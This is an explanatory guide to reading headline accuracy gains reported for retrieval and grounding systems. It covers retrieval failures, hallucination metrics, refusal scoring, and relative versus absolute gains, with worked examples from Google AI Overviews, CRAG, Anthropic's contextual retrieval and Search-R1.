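# How to interpret accuracy gains reported for retrieval and grounding systems

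## How retrieval and grounding systems work, and what a headline gain claims

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, using patterns learned during training from a very large body of writing. It learns nothing new after training ends. It can still produce a fluent answer about last week's news or a company's internal files, but the answer may be false. Researchers call a false or unsupported statement presented as fact a hallucination, though studies define the term differently.

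Grounding is any method that ties a model's answer to outside sources. The best-known form is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages from a document collection, the corpus, and gives them to the model with the question. The name comes from a 2020 paper in which Patrick Lewis and eleven co-authors connected a model to an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining grounding*, an article in the trade publication PPC Land. Companies now sell grounding in web search, maps, licensed financial data and their customers' own documents. They often sum up the benefit in a headline gain, a single figure for how many percent fewer errors the product makes. To judge that figure, readers need to know something about how these systems work and where they fail.

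### One question through a RAG system

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system like those used in industry and published examples of the questions it got wrong. One was "What platform did Sunrise Holidays introduce in April 2019?" The corpus contains the answer, an online booking platform.

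Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into passages called chunks. Their length is a design choice. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) used chunks of about 256 tokens, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) warns that if chunks are too short, no single chunk fully answers some questions, and if they are too long, they include irrelevant text along with the answer. Many designers let neighbouring chunks overlap a little so that a sentence at the edge keeps its context.

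The next step is indexing, in which a separate model converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar numbers, so the system can match paraphrases. The textbook pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also includes a keyword index, which matches exact names and figures.

When the question arrives, the retriever, the component that selects passages, converts it into an embedding too and looks for the passages closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question with embedding *q* and a passage with embedding *p*, it is

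(*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|),

which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The retriever returns the highest-scoring passages, ten by default in the set-up of Han and colleagues. A high score means that a passage resembles the question. It does not mean that the passage answers it, and for this reason many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each passage together and puts the passages in a new order. With reranking switched on, Han and colleagues fetched twenty candidates and kept the best ten.

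The language model then receives the question and the remaining passages, usually with instructions to answer from them and cite a source for each claim. In the Sunrise Holidays case, the retriever found the right document, but splitting it had cut off the sentence that named the online booking platform. The text that reached the model began with the next sentence, about how "this user-friendly platform" attracted customers, and the system replied that the source did not specify the platform.

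### Web search agents and knowledge graphs

A web search agent searches the open web instead of a prepared corpus, and retrieves in a loop rather than once. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Web search*, the model determines from the question whether to search. OpenAI's reasoning models can also open a page, search within it and refine their queries as results come in. The finished answer links to only some of the pages the model consulted, but developers can request the full list of URLs.

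A grounded product may therefore answer some questions without retrieval. Rijo describes an earlier version of Google's service that scored each prompt between 0 and 1 for how much fresh web data would help, then compared the score with a default threshold of 0.3. Newer Gemini models make this judgement internally. Even when a search runs, it depends on what the model already knows. In an example from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, a model that is asked about "MCP" and does not know the term Model Context Protocol may search for "Multi Client Persistence".

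Knowledge graphs store facts that software extracts from the documents as triplets, each made up of two entities and the relation between them, such as (Sunrise Holidays, introduced, online booking platform). The retriever finds the question's entities in the graph and follows their links to other entities. In the comparison by Han and colleagues, some graph-based designs did better than ordinary RAG on questions that require combining several facts, and ordinary RAG did better on questions about a single detail. The extraction captured only about 65% of the entities that served as answers in two standard question sets, so a system that retrieves only triplets could not find the rest.

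### Three places where an answer can go wrong

Any of these systems can make an error because the right passage is not in the corpus, because the retriever does not return it, or because the model misuses it. Barnett and colleagues encountered all three problems while building systems for research, teaching and biomedicine, and Leung and colleagues' examples of failed questions show how each problem appears to a user.

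**The passage is not in the corpus.** The system was asked which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on. The corpus did not contain the answer, but the system replied that it was the New York Stock Exchange. Passages that mentioned New York for other reasons had ranked highly, and the model drew a conclusion from them. The system should have refused, meaning declined to answer or said that it did not know.

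**The passage is not retrieved.** A user asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The corpus held a passage explaining that the country faces the part of the Pacific where 60% of the world's typhoons form, but it said "the country" and never named the Philippines, so the retriever gave it a low score. The user got a vague reply about location, climate and topography. The Sunrise Holidays case was also a retrieval failure, though it was caused by how the text was split.

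**The system retrieves the passage but misuses it.** One question was which of two companies had reduced its liabilities more. The system correctly named InnovateTech, but it added two figures from the passages and gave the reduction as $50 million. The correct amount was $30 million.

How often each of these happens varies with the system. Leung and colleagues examined 377 wrong answers by hand and assigned each to the earliest stage that had gone wrong. They traced 93, about a quarter, to the model's writing, and the other 284 to splitting, retrieval or reordering. This rule favours the earlier stages in the count, since a model may also mishandle a bad set of passages. Still, *From RAG to RICHES* (2024), which describes an experimental system that combines retrieval with the writing, also attributes most failures to the index or the search. Of 50 failed questions, 40% failed because the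 index held no usable statement of the fact, 52% because the search missed a statement that was there, and 8% because the model went beyond partial evidence. Fifty questions from one unusual system are too few to establish the proportions for other systems.

Retrieval faults can often be fixed. Leung and colleagues changed how their system split documents and gave the model more passages, without changing the model itself. An automatic grader counted 534 wrong answers on 3,108 questions, down from 832. So systems described as "with retrieval" can differ greatly in quality even when they use the same model.

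Better retrieval does not remove every error. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated questions whose passages contained enough information for an answer from questions whose passages did not. Models of that time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, sometimes answered incorrectly even when the passages contained enough information.

### Why retrieval should help, and why it cannot guarantee truth

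The case for retrieval is strongest for facts that a model is least likely to have memorized, such as recent or private ones. OpenAI's product announcement *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) shows an older model answering a question about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason with a contract from the previous offseason. A model also can't learn from public training text what a university course covered in week 6, which is the sort of question students ask the tutoring system of Barnett and colleagues.

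Rare facts are a less obvious case. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about obscure artworks and little-cited papers, and about invented ones. The models were more likely to decline to answer about the invented items and to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that rare facts appear in the training data just enough for a guess to be right occasionally. A retriever can supply the relevant document so that the model doesn't have to guess.

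There is good evidence that web search reduces hallucination. In their main test, Fan and colleagues ran the same models with and without it on difficult questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. In the first three fields, they counted a claim as hallucinated if the cited source did not exist or did not support it. In programming, they counted whole responses that contained invented packages or functions. With search, the average hallucination rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode. Since the models stayed the same, search is the likely cause of these large reductions. On the legal questions, however, the GPT-5.2 rate rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

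In the same test, search helped the models cite real papers more than it helped them report correctly what those papers say, partly because the models could not open many of the PDFs they found. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell by about three-quarters, from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share whose content the source did not back fell by less than a third, from 73.8% to 51.6%.

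An answer with a citation can still be false. Correctness is whether an answer is true, and support is whether the cited or retrieved source backs it. An answer can have either one without the other. If a retrieved page is wrong and the model repeats it faithfully, the answer is supported but false. Joren and colleagues allow for this by defining a passage as sufficient if it yields a plausible answer, even though that answer may be incorrect.

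Cited pages can also fail to support a claim, even when they are good sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected the summaries that Google places above its search results over 40 days in March and April 2026, and broke them into 98,020 separate claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. About 4% conflicted with the cited text and 7% did not appear in it, though some of that 7% may have been in parts of the pages that the researchers' software could not read. Claims that cited more credible sources were not noticeably better supported. In one case from *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's medical summaries, a summary told a user to keep a child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that instruction.

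Retrieval can also change how often a model declines to answer. When Joren and colleagues supplied passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Accuracy improved overall, but some of the former refusals became wrong answers, which a count of correct answers alone doesn't show.

### The parts of a headline gain

A headline gain summarizes an experiment in one number. OpenSearch's *Vectors vs. hallucinations* (2026), a blog summary of a conference talk, reports production systems in which hallucination rates "dropped by over 80%". OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3 Instant, when using the web, reduces hallucination rates by 26.8% on questions from fields such as medicine, law and finance. Either number may be accurate, but a reader needs five more pieces of information to know what it means. The OpenAI claim shows how many of these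 can be missing.

| Part | What it settles | In the claim by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | What counts as an error, and how the percentage is calculated | "Hallucination rates", with no definition and no starting rate |
| Baseline | Which system the new one is compared with | "Prior models" |
| Question set | What the systems had to answer | An internal evaluation of higher-stakes topics |
| Grader | Who or what marked the answers | Not stated |
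| Sample size | How many answers the figure rests on | Not stated |

OpenAI also reports a reduction of 19.7% for the new model without the web. Both this figure and the 26.8% reduction with the web compare a newer model with older ones, apparently under the same conditions, so neither measures what web search itself contributes. The reductions were smaller on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, at 22.5% with the web and 9.6% without it.

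A claim with missing parts can still be true. Companies write announcements for customers, and the details may exist in an internal document. But without those details, a reader cannot tell a large improvement from a small one or identify its cause.

A simpler, invented claim makes the parts easier to work with. Suppose a vendor advertises a question-answering service with retrieval and says that it "cuts hallucinations by 60%". The claim is based on a test of 250 questions, in which an older model without retrieval gave 50 wrong answers and the vendor's product gave 20.

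## Find out what was counted as an error

The vendor's claim to cut hallucinations by 60% is based on a count of wrong answers, which fell from 50 to 20. Another company could use "hallucination" to mean a statement that its cited sources do not support, and could count individual statements instead of whole answers. Both uses are common and neither is dishonest, but they can produce very different percentages for the same product.

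### Correct answers and supported answers

An answer can be correct or incorrect, and the cited page may or may not support it. One question can illustrate all four combinations. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. While checking the reference answers, they noticed that history.com and Wikipedia gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. Suppose one of the two dates is right, and a system is asked for the date and cites a page with its answer.

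| | The cited page backs the answer | The cited page does not back the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | The system gives the right date and cites the site that states it | The system gives the right date from memory and cites a page about Nixon that never mentions his retirement |
| **False** | The system faithfully repeats the wrong date from the site that has it | The system gives a date that appears on neither site |

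Xu and colleagues checked the claims in Google's AI Overviews against the cited pages. One Overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but the cited pages explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit, so the claim was false as well as unsupported. Only 48% of the claims on climate topics had support, mostly because Google took temperatures and forecasts from a live feed, and the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. Many of the unsupported weather claims may have been accurate when Google displayed them.

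At the request of The New York Times, Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, checked the same set of Google's AI Overviews for correct answers and for support from the cited sources. Webb (2026) explains in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that the company typed SimpleQA questions into Google and saved the Overviews along with the cited text. One language model then compared each Overview with the reference answer, and another checked every claim in it against the citations. Of 1,609 Overviews written by Google's Gemini 3 model, 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% gave the correct answer and had support for every claim. Another 52% gave the correct answer but contained at least one claim that the cited text did not support.

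The two measures moved in opposite directions when Google replaced the model behind the Overviews. On the 158 questions that Oumi could compare, the share of correct Overviews rose from 89% with Gemini 2 to 94% with Gemini 3, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The rise in accuracy is weak evidence because it amounts to only about eight questions, compared with about 22 for the fall in support.

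Part of the gap between 91% and 39% comes from the strictness of the support test. Oumi judged correctness only on the answer to the question, but a single unsupported side remark made an Overview fail the support test. The company also checked claims only against the passages that Google's links pointed to, so it could mark a claim as unsupported even if other text on the same page supported it.

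Google objected that SimpleQA does not resemble what people type into a search engine, and that some of its reference answers are wrong. It prefers *SimpleQA Verified*, a 1,000-question version that Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built partly to remove such mistakes. The objection about wrong answers has some force, because Wei and colleagues themselves estimated that about 3% of their questions were faulty, which is a lot compared with an error rate of 9%. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3% on the two versions. In any case, a wrong reference answer does not affect whether a cited passage supports a claim.

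### One set of errors, several rates

A hallucination rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make one. The choice of denominator can change the rate as much as the system does.

The 11.0% unsupported rate that Xu and colleagues found is a share of individual claims. The average Overview contained 13 claims, and 58% of Overviews had at least one that was unsupported. Long answers do worse on this second measure because they have more claims that could be unsupported. If every Overview had 13 claims and the unsupported ones fell at random, only about 22% of Overviews would have support for every claim. The actual figure was 41.9% because the unsupported claims cluster, with 64 Overviews having no supported claims at all.

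The error count also depends on the researchers' choices. They counted a claim as supported even if the page backed it only in vaguer terms, which was true of 4.4% of claims. They did not read cited pages on social media and video sites, which counted against Google. If those pages backed every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would drop from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

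Oumi reported that 33% of the same product's claims were unsupported. It used obscure factual questions and checked claims against linked passages, while Xu and colleagues used trending searches and checked claims against full pages. Both figures can be right, since they measure different things. A company comparing its own product with Google's would have to copy one of the two procedures in full.

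Secondhand accounts of a result can also misstate the denominator. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reported that the share of correct answers without full support had risen from 37% to 56%. In Oumi's chart, those are shares of all 158 Overviews, including the incorrect ones. The shares of correct answers that lacked full support were about 42% and 60%.

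In tests that grade whole answers, the choice of denominator turns on what happens to refusals. Let *C* be the number of correct answers, *W* the number of wrong ones and *R* the number of refusals. Researchers divide *W* by at least three different totals:

- all questions, *C* + *W* + *R*
- attempted questions, *C* + *W*
- questions that the system did not answer correctly, *W* + *R*

Artificial Analysis uses the last of these rates in its AA-Omniscience test, and adds partially correct answers to the denominator. The rates can differ widely, as the published SimpleQA results for two models from 2024 show. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% wrongly, and refused 1.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% wrongly, and refused 35.0%.

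| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 60.8% | 36.1% |
| Attempted questions | 61.4% | 55.5% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 98.4% | 50.8% |

Claude's advantage is about 25 percentage points in the top row, 6 in the middle row and 48 in the bottom row, and an advertiser could truthfully quote any of these figures.

The bottom row shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so a model can have a low rate and still make many errors. In the test by Artificial Analysis, which allowed no retrieval, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%. But it answered just 16% of the questions correctly, and 26% of the remaining 84% is about 22% of all questions, so it gave more wrong answers than correct ones.

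### How scoring rules treat refusals

Plain accuracy gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes guessing the best strategy, since a guess sometimes earns a point and a refusal never does. The paper argues that models keep guessing partly because developers tune them to do well on such tests, and extends the argument to models with search and retrieval.

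OpenAI's article of the same title, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares two models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate, answering 24% of the questions correctly compared with 22% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 26% for the newer model. The newer model declined to answer about half of the questions, while o4-mini declined almost none.

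In SimpleQA, a grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and has to be strict about hedging. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup. A response that names the right player, Wout Weghorst, but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored counts as incorrect. A response that tells the user to look it up online counts as not attempted.

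To turn the three grades into one score, Wei and colleagues suggest awarding 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −*p* for a wrong answer. The choice of *p* decides when a system should speak. If a system has probability *q* of being right, answering earns on average

*q* − *p*(1 − *q*),

which is better than the zero for refusing only when *q* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). With a penalty of 1, the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 9, it should be more than 90% sure. The penalty expresses how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good that a correct one does, and this differs between a film quiz and a drug dose.

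*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a RAG benchmark built mainly at Meta, deducts 1 point for an incorrect answer. Its automatic grading gives 1 point for an accurate answer and 0 for a missing one. Human graders could also award 0.5 for a useful answer with minor errors. The researchers call the average score truthfulness, and it appears below on a scale from −100 to 100.

Under this rule, retrieval could raise accuracy but lower the score. GPT-4 Turbo answered 33.5% of the questions correctly alone and 43.6% when a simple RAG system supplied it with web pages and knowledge-graph facts. But its wrong answers rose from 13.5% to 30.1% because it refused far less often, so its score fell from 20.0 to 13.4. The same kind of retrieval clearly improved Llama 3 70B's results. Its correct answers rose from 32.3% to 40.6% and its wrong answers only from 28.9% to 31.6%, which raised its score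 from 3.4 to 9.1. The researchers attribute the additional errors to irrelevant search results.

They also asked human graders to mark answers from five commercial systems from 2024. The table leaves out answers with minor errors, so the percentages in each row do not add up to 100.

| System | Fully correct | Wrong | No answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | 62.6% | 17.9% | 7.8% | 50.6 |
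| Gemini Advanced | 60.8% | 16.6% | 12.5% | 49.3 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 59.8% | 25.0% | 1.9% | 41.5 |
| Perplexity.ai | 55.8% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 34.9 |
| Meta SG | 52.5% | 16.0% | 21.8% | 41.4 |

Meta's own system, Meta SG, gives the fewest fully correct answers but also the fewest wrong ones. Its score is level with that of ChatGPT Plus. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 2 instead of 1, Meta SG would lead ChatGPT Plus by about 25 to 16, and Copilot Pro would lose its lead over Gemini Advanced. The right ranking for a buyer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

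### The invented claim under each rule

In the vendor's test, the older system answered 190 questions correctly and 50 incorrectly, and refused 10. The new product answered 200 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and refused 30.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all 250 questions | 76% | 80% |
| Refused, of all 250 questions | 4% | 12% |
| Wrong, of all 250 questions | 20% | 8% |
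| Wrong, of attempted questions (240, then 220) | 20.8% | 9.1% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly (60, then 50) | 83.3% | 40% |
| Score with +1, 0 and −1, on the scale to 100 | 56 | 72 |

The vendor's arithmetic is right. Wrong answers fell by 60%, and the two other denominators would have given falls of 56% and 52%. The score also improved, so the product did better than the older system even under a rule that gives no credit for refusing. But the headline leaves out that the product answered only ten more of the 250 questions correctly. That would disappoint a customer who hoped for many more correct answers, but not one who mainly wanted to avoid wrong ones.

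### When more refusals are a benefit

There were 30 fewer wrong answers, 10 more correct answers and 20 more refusals. These totals have more than one possible explanation. The product may have corrected 10 errors and replaced 20 others with refusals, in which case every new refusal spared a customer a false answer. Or it may have corrected 30 errors and refused 20 questions that the older system had answered correctly. Only a question-by-question comparison of the two systems can show which happened.

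A refusal is a benefit when the system would otherwise have been wrong and the user can find the answer elsewhere or act safely without it, but a loss when the system could have answered correctly. With retrieval, this often depends on the passages. If they contain the answer, a refusal is usually a loss. Refusing is the right response if the passages do not contain the answer and the model does not know it either.

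Joren and colleagues tested whether models behave this way. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort questions from three standard sets by whether the passages held enough information for an answer. The sorting was right on 93% of 115 difficult examples that people had labelled. When the passages were inadequate, the models refused more often, but they also gave more wrong answers, often when they should have refused.

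Retrieval lowered refusals from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, a much smaller drop than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures compare the models with and without retrieval, so they do not isolate the effect of bad passages. The researchers suggest that any passage, helpful or not, may raise a model's confidence.

Making the system refuse whenever the passages are inadequate would discard many good answers, because the models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they knew the answer from training, sometimes the passages filled a gap in what they knew, and sometimes the question left only two options to guess between. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the check on the passages with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and let the system refuse when the two together predicted an error. Among the questions the models still answered, the share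 of correct answers rose by 2% to 10%, a larger gain than the same number of random refusals would be expected to give.

Some tests give so much credit for refusals that their scores hide unnecessary ones. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a correct refusal as accurate and defines hallucination as answering when the system should have refused. By that standard, its method reached 96% to 98% accuracy on 50 questions, although with GPT-4o it refused 10% of the questions it could have answered. In a further test of 100 questions, the right response was always to refuse, so a program that refused every question would have had a perfect score, and a true answer from memory would have counted as a hallucination.

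Scoring +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer is less generous to models that decline to answer, but it can still rank them too high when the questions are hard. Artificial Analysis notes that a model that refused every question in its test would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36. The share of correct answers should therefore always appear beside any score that rewards caution.

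Developers can also change how readily a model refuses to answer without giving it any new information. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that rewarded models for answering "I don't know". The size of the reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers, and moderate rewards cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of performance. The vendor's 20 additional refusals could have come from a similar adjustment, in which case retrieval would account for less of the 60%.

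## Convert percentages into errors avoided

The vendor's service cut wrong answers from 20% of questions to 8%. Several figures can describe that change. Let *e*₀ and *e*₁ be the old and new error rates, and *a*₀ and *a*₁ the old and new accuracies (the shares of questions answered correctly).

- Absolute gain = *e*₀ − *e*₁, in percentage points
- Relative gain = (*e*₀ − *e*₁) / *e*₀, in percent
- Ratio of accuracies = *a*₁ / *a*₀
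- Questions per error avoided = 1 / (*e*₀ − *e*₁), with the rates written as fractions

The table applies them to the vendor's test and to a second invented pair of systems that rarely make mistakes and never refuse.

| | From 20% wrong to 8% | From 2% wrong to 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gain | 60% | 60% |
| Absolute gain | 12 points | 1.2 points |
| Questions per error avoided | about 8 | about 83 |
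| Ratio of accuracies | 1.05 | 1.01 |

Both companies could advertise "60% fewer errors", but customers of the first would avoid one wrong answer in about every 8 questions, and customers of the second one in about every 83. In a test of 250 questions, the second company's system would give two wrong answers instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

If accuracy rises from *a*₀ to *a*₁, the absolute gain is *a*₁ − *a*₀, and 1 divided by the gain is the number of questions per additional correct answer. The vendor's accuracy rose from 76% to 80%, so customers get one more correct answer in every 25 questions. This is much less than the one wrong answer avoided in every 8 questions, because refusals rose too.

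These conversions require a starting rate, which OpenAI did not give when it reported a 26.8% reduction in hallucinations. If the older models hallucinated in 10% of answers, the newer one avoids one hallucination in about 37 answers, but if they hallucinated in only 1%, it avoids one in about 373.

### Anthropic's 67% fewer failed retrievals

Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024) describes a method for chunks that have lost their context, as in the Sunrise Holidays case. In one example, a chunk of a financial filing contains the words "the company's revenue grew by 3%" but not the company's name or the quarter. Before indexing, a language model reads the whole document and writes 50 to 100 tokens that supply the missing details. The software adds this text to the start of the chunk so that both the embedding and the keyword index can match it.

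Anthropic measured the share of relevant documents missing from the first 20 retrieved chunks, averaged over collections of code, fiction and scientific papers.

| System | Failed retrievals | Relative gain | Absolute gain | Relevant documents per failure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 5.7% | | | |
| Added context in the embeddings | 3.7% | 35% | 2.0 points | 50 |
| Added context in the keyword index too | 2.9% | 49% | 2.8 points | 36 |
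| The same with a reranker | 1.9% | 67% | 3.8 points | 26 |

The 67% in the announcement is correct and refers to the drop in the retrieval failure rate, from 5.7% to 1.9%. Equivalently, the success rate rose from 94.3% to 98.1%, so the retriever found about 4% more relevant documents. Part of the gain came from adding a reranker, which the starting system lacked. Still, Anthropic found that the added context helped with every embedding model and every collection it tried.

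Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, later tested whether methods that need less computation would do as well as Anthropic's recipe. They used 200 Wikipedia articles and 1,585 research papers, with an open model writing the context. On both collections, retrieval ranked the evidence better with plain chunks split at section boundaries than with fixed-length chunks plus added context. The differences were small. Even with headings added, the section-based chunks led by only 0.022 on Wikipedia and 0.012 on the papers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

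### From better retrieval to better answers

Anthropic writes that its retrieval gain "directly translates to better performance in downstream tasks", but the post gives no figures for answers. How much of the gain reaches the answers depends on how the model performs when the retriever finds the right passage (a hit) and when it does not (a miss):

accuracy = P(hit) × accuracy after a hit + P(miss) × accuracy after a miss.

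Every question is either a hit or a miss, so if the two accuracies stay the same, better retrieval raises overall accuracy by

fall in P(miss) × (accuracy after a hit − accuracy after a miss).

Suppose a model answers 85% of questions correctly after a hit and 30% after a miss, and that Anthropic's failure rates are shares of questions. A 3.8-point fall in misses then raises accuracy by 3.8 × 0.55, or about 2.1 points, from 81.9% to 84.0%. If the model never refuses, wrong answers fall from 18.1% to 16.0%. The 67% reduction in failed retrievals therefore produces a 12% reduction in wrong answers, or one error avoided in about 48 questions. Accuracy would rise by the full 3.8 points only if the model were always right after a hit and always wrong after a miss.

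When retrieval misses the relevant text, models can often still answer correctly from what they learned in training. In *EAR* (2026), which compares ways to split documents, a DeepSeek model answered 83% of multiple-choice questions correctly without retrieval, and none of the retrieval settings beat that score. A Mistral model scored 2.0 to 3.3 points higher with one form of retrieval than with its best prompt alone, though that difference could be due to chance.

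Models also give wrong answers after a hit, when the retriever has found the right material. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (2025) describes a retriever that, at its best settings, had a hit rate of over 95%. Retrieval raised the model's accuracy from 36% to 59%, a large benefit of about one more correct answer in every four questions. The results table lists this gain as 23%, but it is 23 percentage points, or a relative gain of 64%. A better retriever could add little more. If the hit rate was 95% and the model was right 36% of the time after a miss, its accuracy after a hit was about 60%, and a perfect retriever would add only about 1.2 points.

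Accuracy after a hit can also fall as retrieval improves. One way to get more hits is to give the model more passages. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), this raised the share of questions for which the model received the right passage from 69.9% to 79.6%, but answer quality did not rise steadily with it. The researchers suggest that the additional text may distract the model. For questions that need several facts, finding the passages is only the first step. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026), keeping a register of what it still needed to find out made a search agent more accurate. Fewer of the remaining failures came from a missing passage, but more came from faulty reasoning or refusals.

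Two studies tested how contextual retrieval or a similar method affected the generated answers. In *Reconstructing Context* (2025), Merola and Singh combined Anthropic's method with keyword search and a reranker. Retrieval improved, but they found no significant difference in the answers.

In *Upgrade the Retriever First*, Mangla (2026) mainly tested a cheaper method, in which a model writes a title, summary, keywords and likely questions for each chunk. On 951 questions about research papers, it performed about as well as contextual retrieval. It found 5.5 points more of the evidence than placing the section headings in front of each chunk, which costs nothing. The answers improved by only 1.4 points on a 100-point scale of word overlap with the reference answers, which was within the margin of error. With a reranker, the retrieval advantage shrank to 0.4 points. The model that wrote the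 answers was small, and a stronger one might have used the evidence better.

Better retrieval can prevent many more errors when a system starts with many retrieval failures. In Leung and colleagues' system, most errors arose before the model wrote anything, and the changes to splitting and retrieval cut wrong answers by 36%. That is an absolute gain of 9.6 percentage points, or about one error avoided in every ten questions.

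### Search-R1 and its changing percentage

Academic abstracts often give relative gains too. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to decide when to search and what to search for, rewarding them only for correct final answers. The abstract reports improvements of 24% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for a 3-billion-parameter one "over various RAG baselines". These are relative gains in accuracy, averaged over seven question sets, so readers need the results table to find the scores.

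For the smaller model, accuracy rose 5.5 points, from 27.0% with ordinary RAG to 32.5%, or one more correct answer in about 18 questions. The larger model's figures are harder to follow because the comparison changed between versions. The first version of *Search-R1*, from March 2025, reported 26% instead of 24%.

| Larger model | Baseline | Search-R1 | Relative gain in accuracy | Absolute gain | Questions per additional correct answer |
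|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, against ordinary RAG | 30.4% | 38.4% | 26% | 8.0 points | 12.5 |
| August 2025, against ordinary RAG | 30.4% | 43.1% | 42% | 12.7 points | 7.9 |
| August 2025, against a trained search model | 34.8% | 43.1% | 24% | 8.3 points | 12.0 |

Search-R1's accuracy rose by nearly five points between the two versions, but the percentage improvement in the abstract fell to 24%. The August version added a stronger competitor, a model trained on its own successful searches, and the 24% matches the comparison with that model. The introduction to the same version still gives 41%, which matches the comparison with ordinary RAG.

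An "average relative improvement" can also be calculated in two ways, either by comparing average scores or by averaging the relative gains on each question set. Jin and colleagues' figures match the first method, which gives a 42% gain over ordinary RAG across seven question sets. The second method gives 74%. Most of the difference comes from MuSiQue, a set of hard questions on which accuracy rose from 5.8% to 19.6%. That is a relative gain of 238%, although the absolute gain of 13.8 points is close to the average.

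### The threefold gain from a knowledge graph

A low starting score can also make a ratio of accuracies look impressive. In a press release, data.world (2023), which sells data catalogues built on knowledge graphs, advertised a "3x uptick" in the accuracy of answers from company databases. Its researchers, Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), had tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about an insurance database in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*. In one condition, the model received the definitions of 13 tables and wrote queries in SQL, the standard database language. In the other, it received a description of the business concepts and their relationships, and wrote queries for a knowledge graph of the same data.

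Accuracy rose from 16.7% to 54.2%. This pair of numbers allows at least four headlines:

- accuracy more than tripled
- accuracy rose by 225%
- accuracy rose by 37.5 points (the paper itself says "37.5%")
- errors fell by 45%

The gain was large by any of these measures, with more than one extra correct answer for every three questions. But the better system still failed on 45.8% of attempts. Some of those failures were minor, because a query that returned the right dates but the wrong claim identifier counted as inaccurate.

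The ratio also varied widely with the type of question. For calculations that needed only a few tables, accuracy rose from 37.4% to 66.9%, or 1.8 times. For simple reports that needed more than four tables, it rose from 0% to 35.7%. The ratio for the reports is undefined because their starting accuracy was zero, but their absolute gain was 35.7 percentage points, compared with 29.5 for the calculations.

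Another company, dbt Labs, repeated part of the test in 2023 and again in 2026. It sells a semantic layer, which is a set of business definitions. The model picks the definitions it needs, and ordinary software then writes the query. So dbt Labs tested a similar idea, not data.world's own graph. *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) reports results for 11 of the questions, each asked 20 times.

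| Test | SQL written by the model | Semantic layer | Ratio | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, GPT-4, original tables | 32.7% | 60.5% | 1.85 | 27.8 points |
| 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex (same scores), original tables | 64.5% | 72.7% | 1.13 | 8.2 points |
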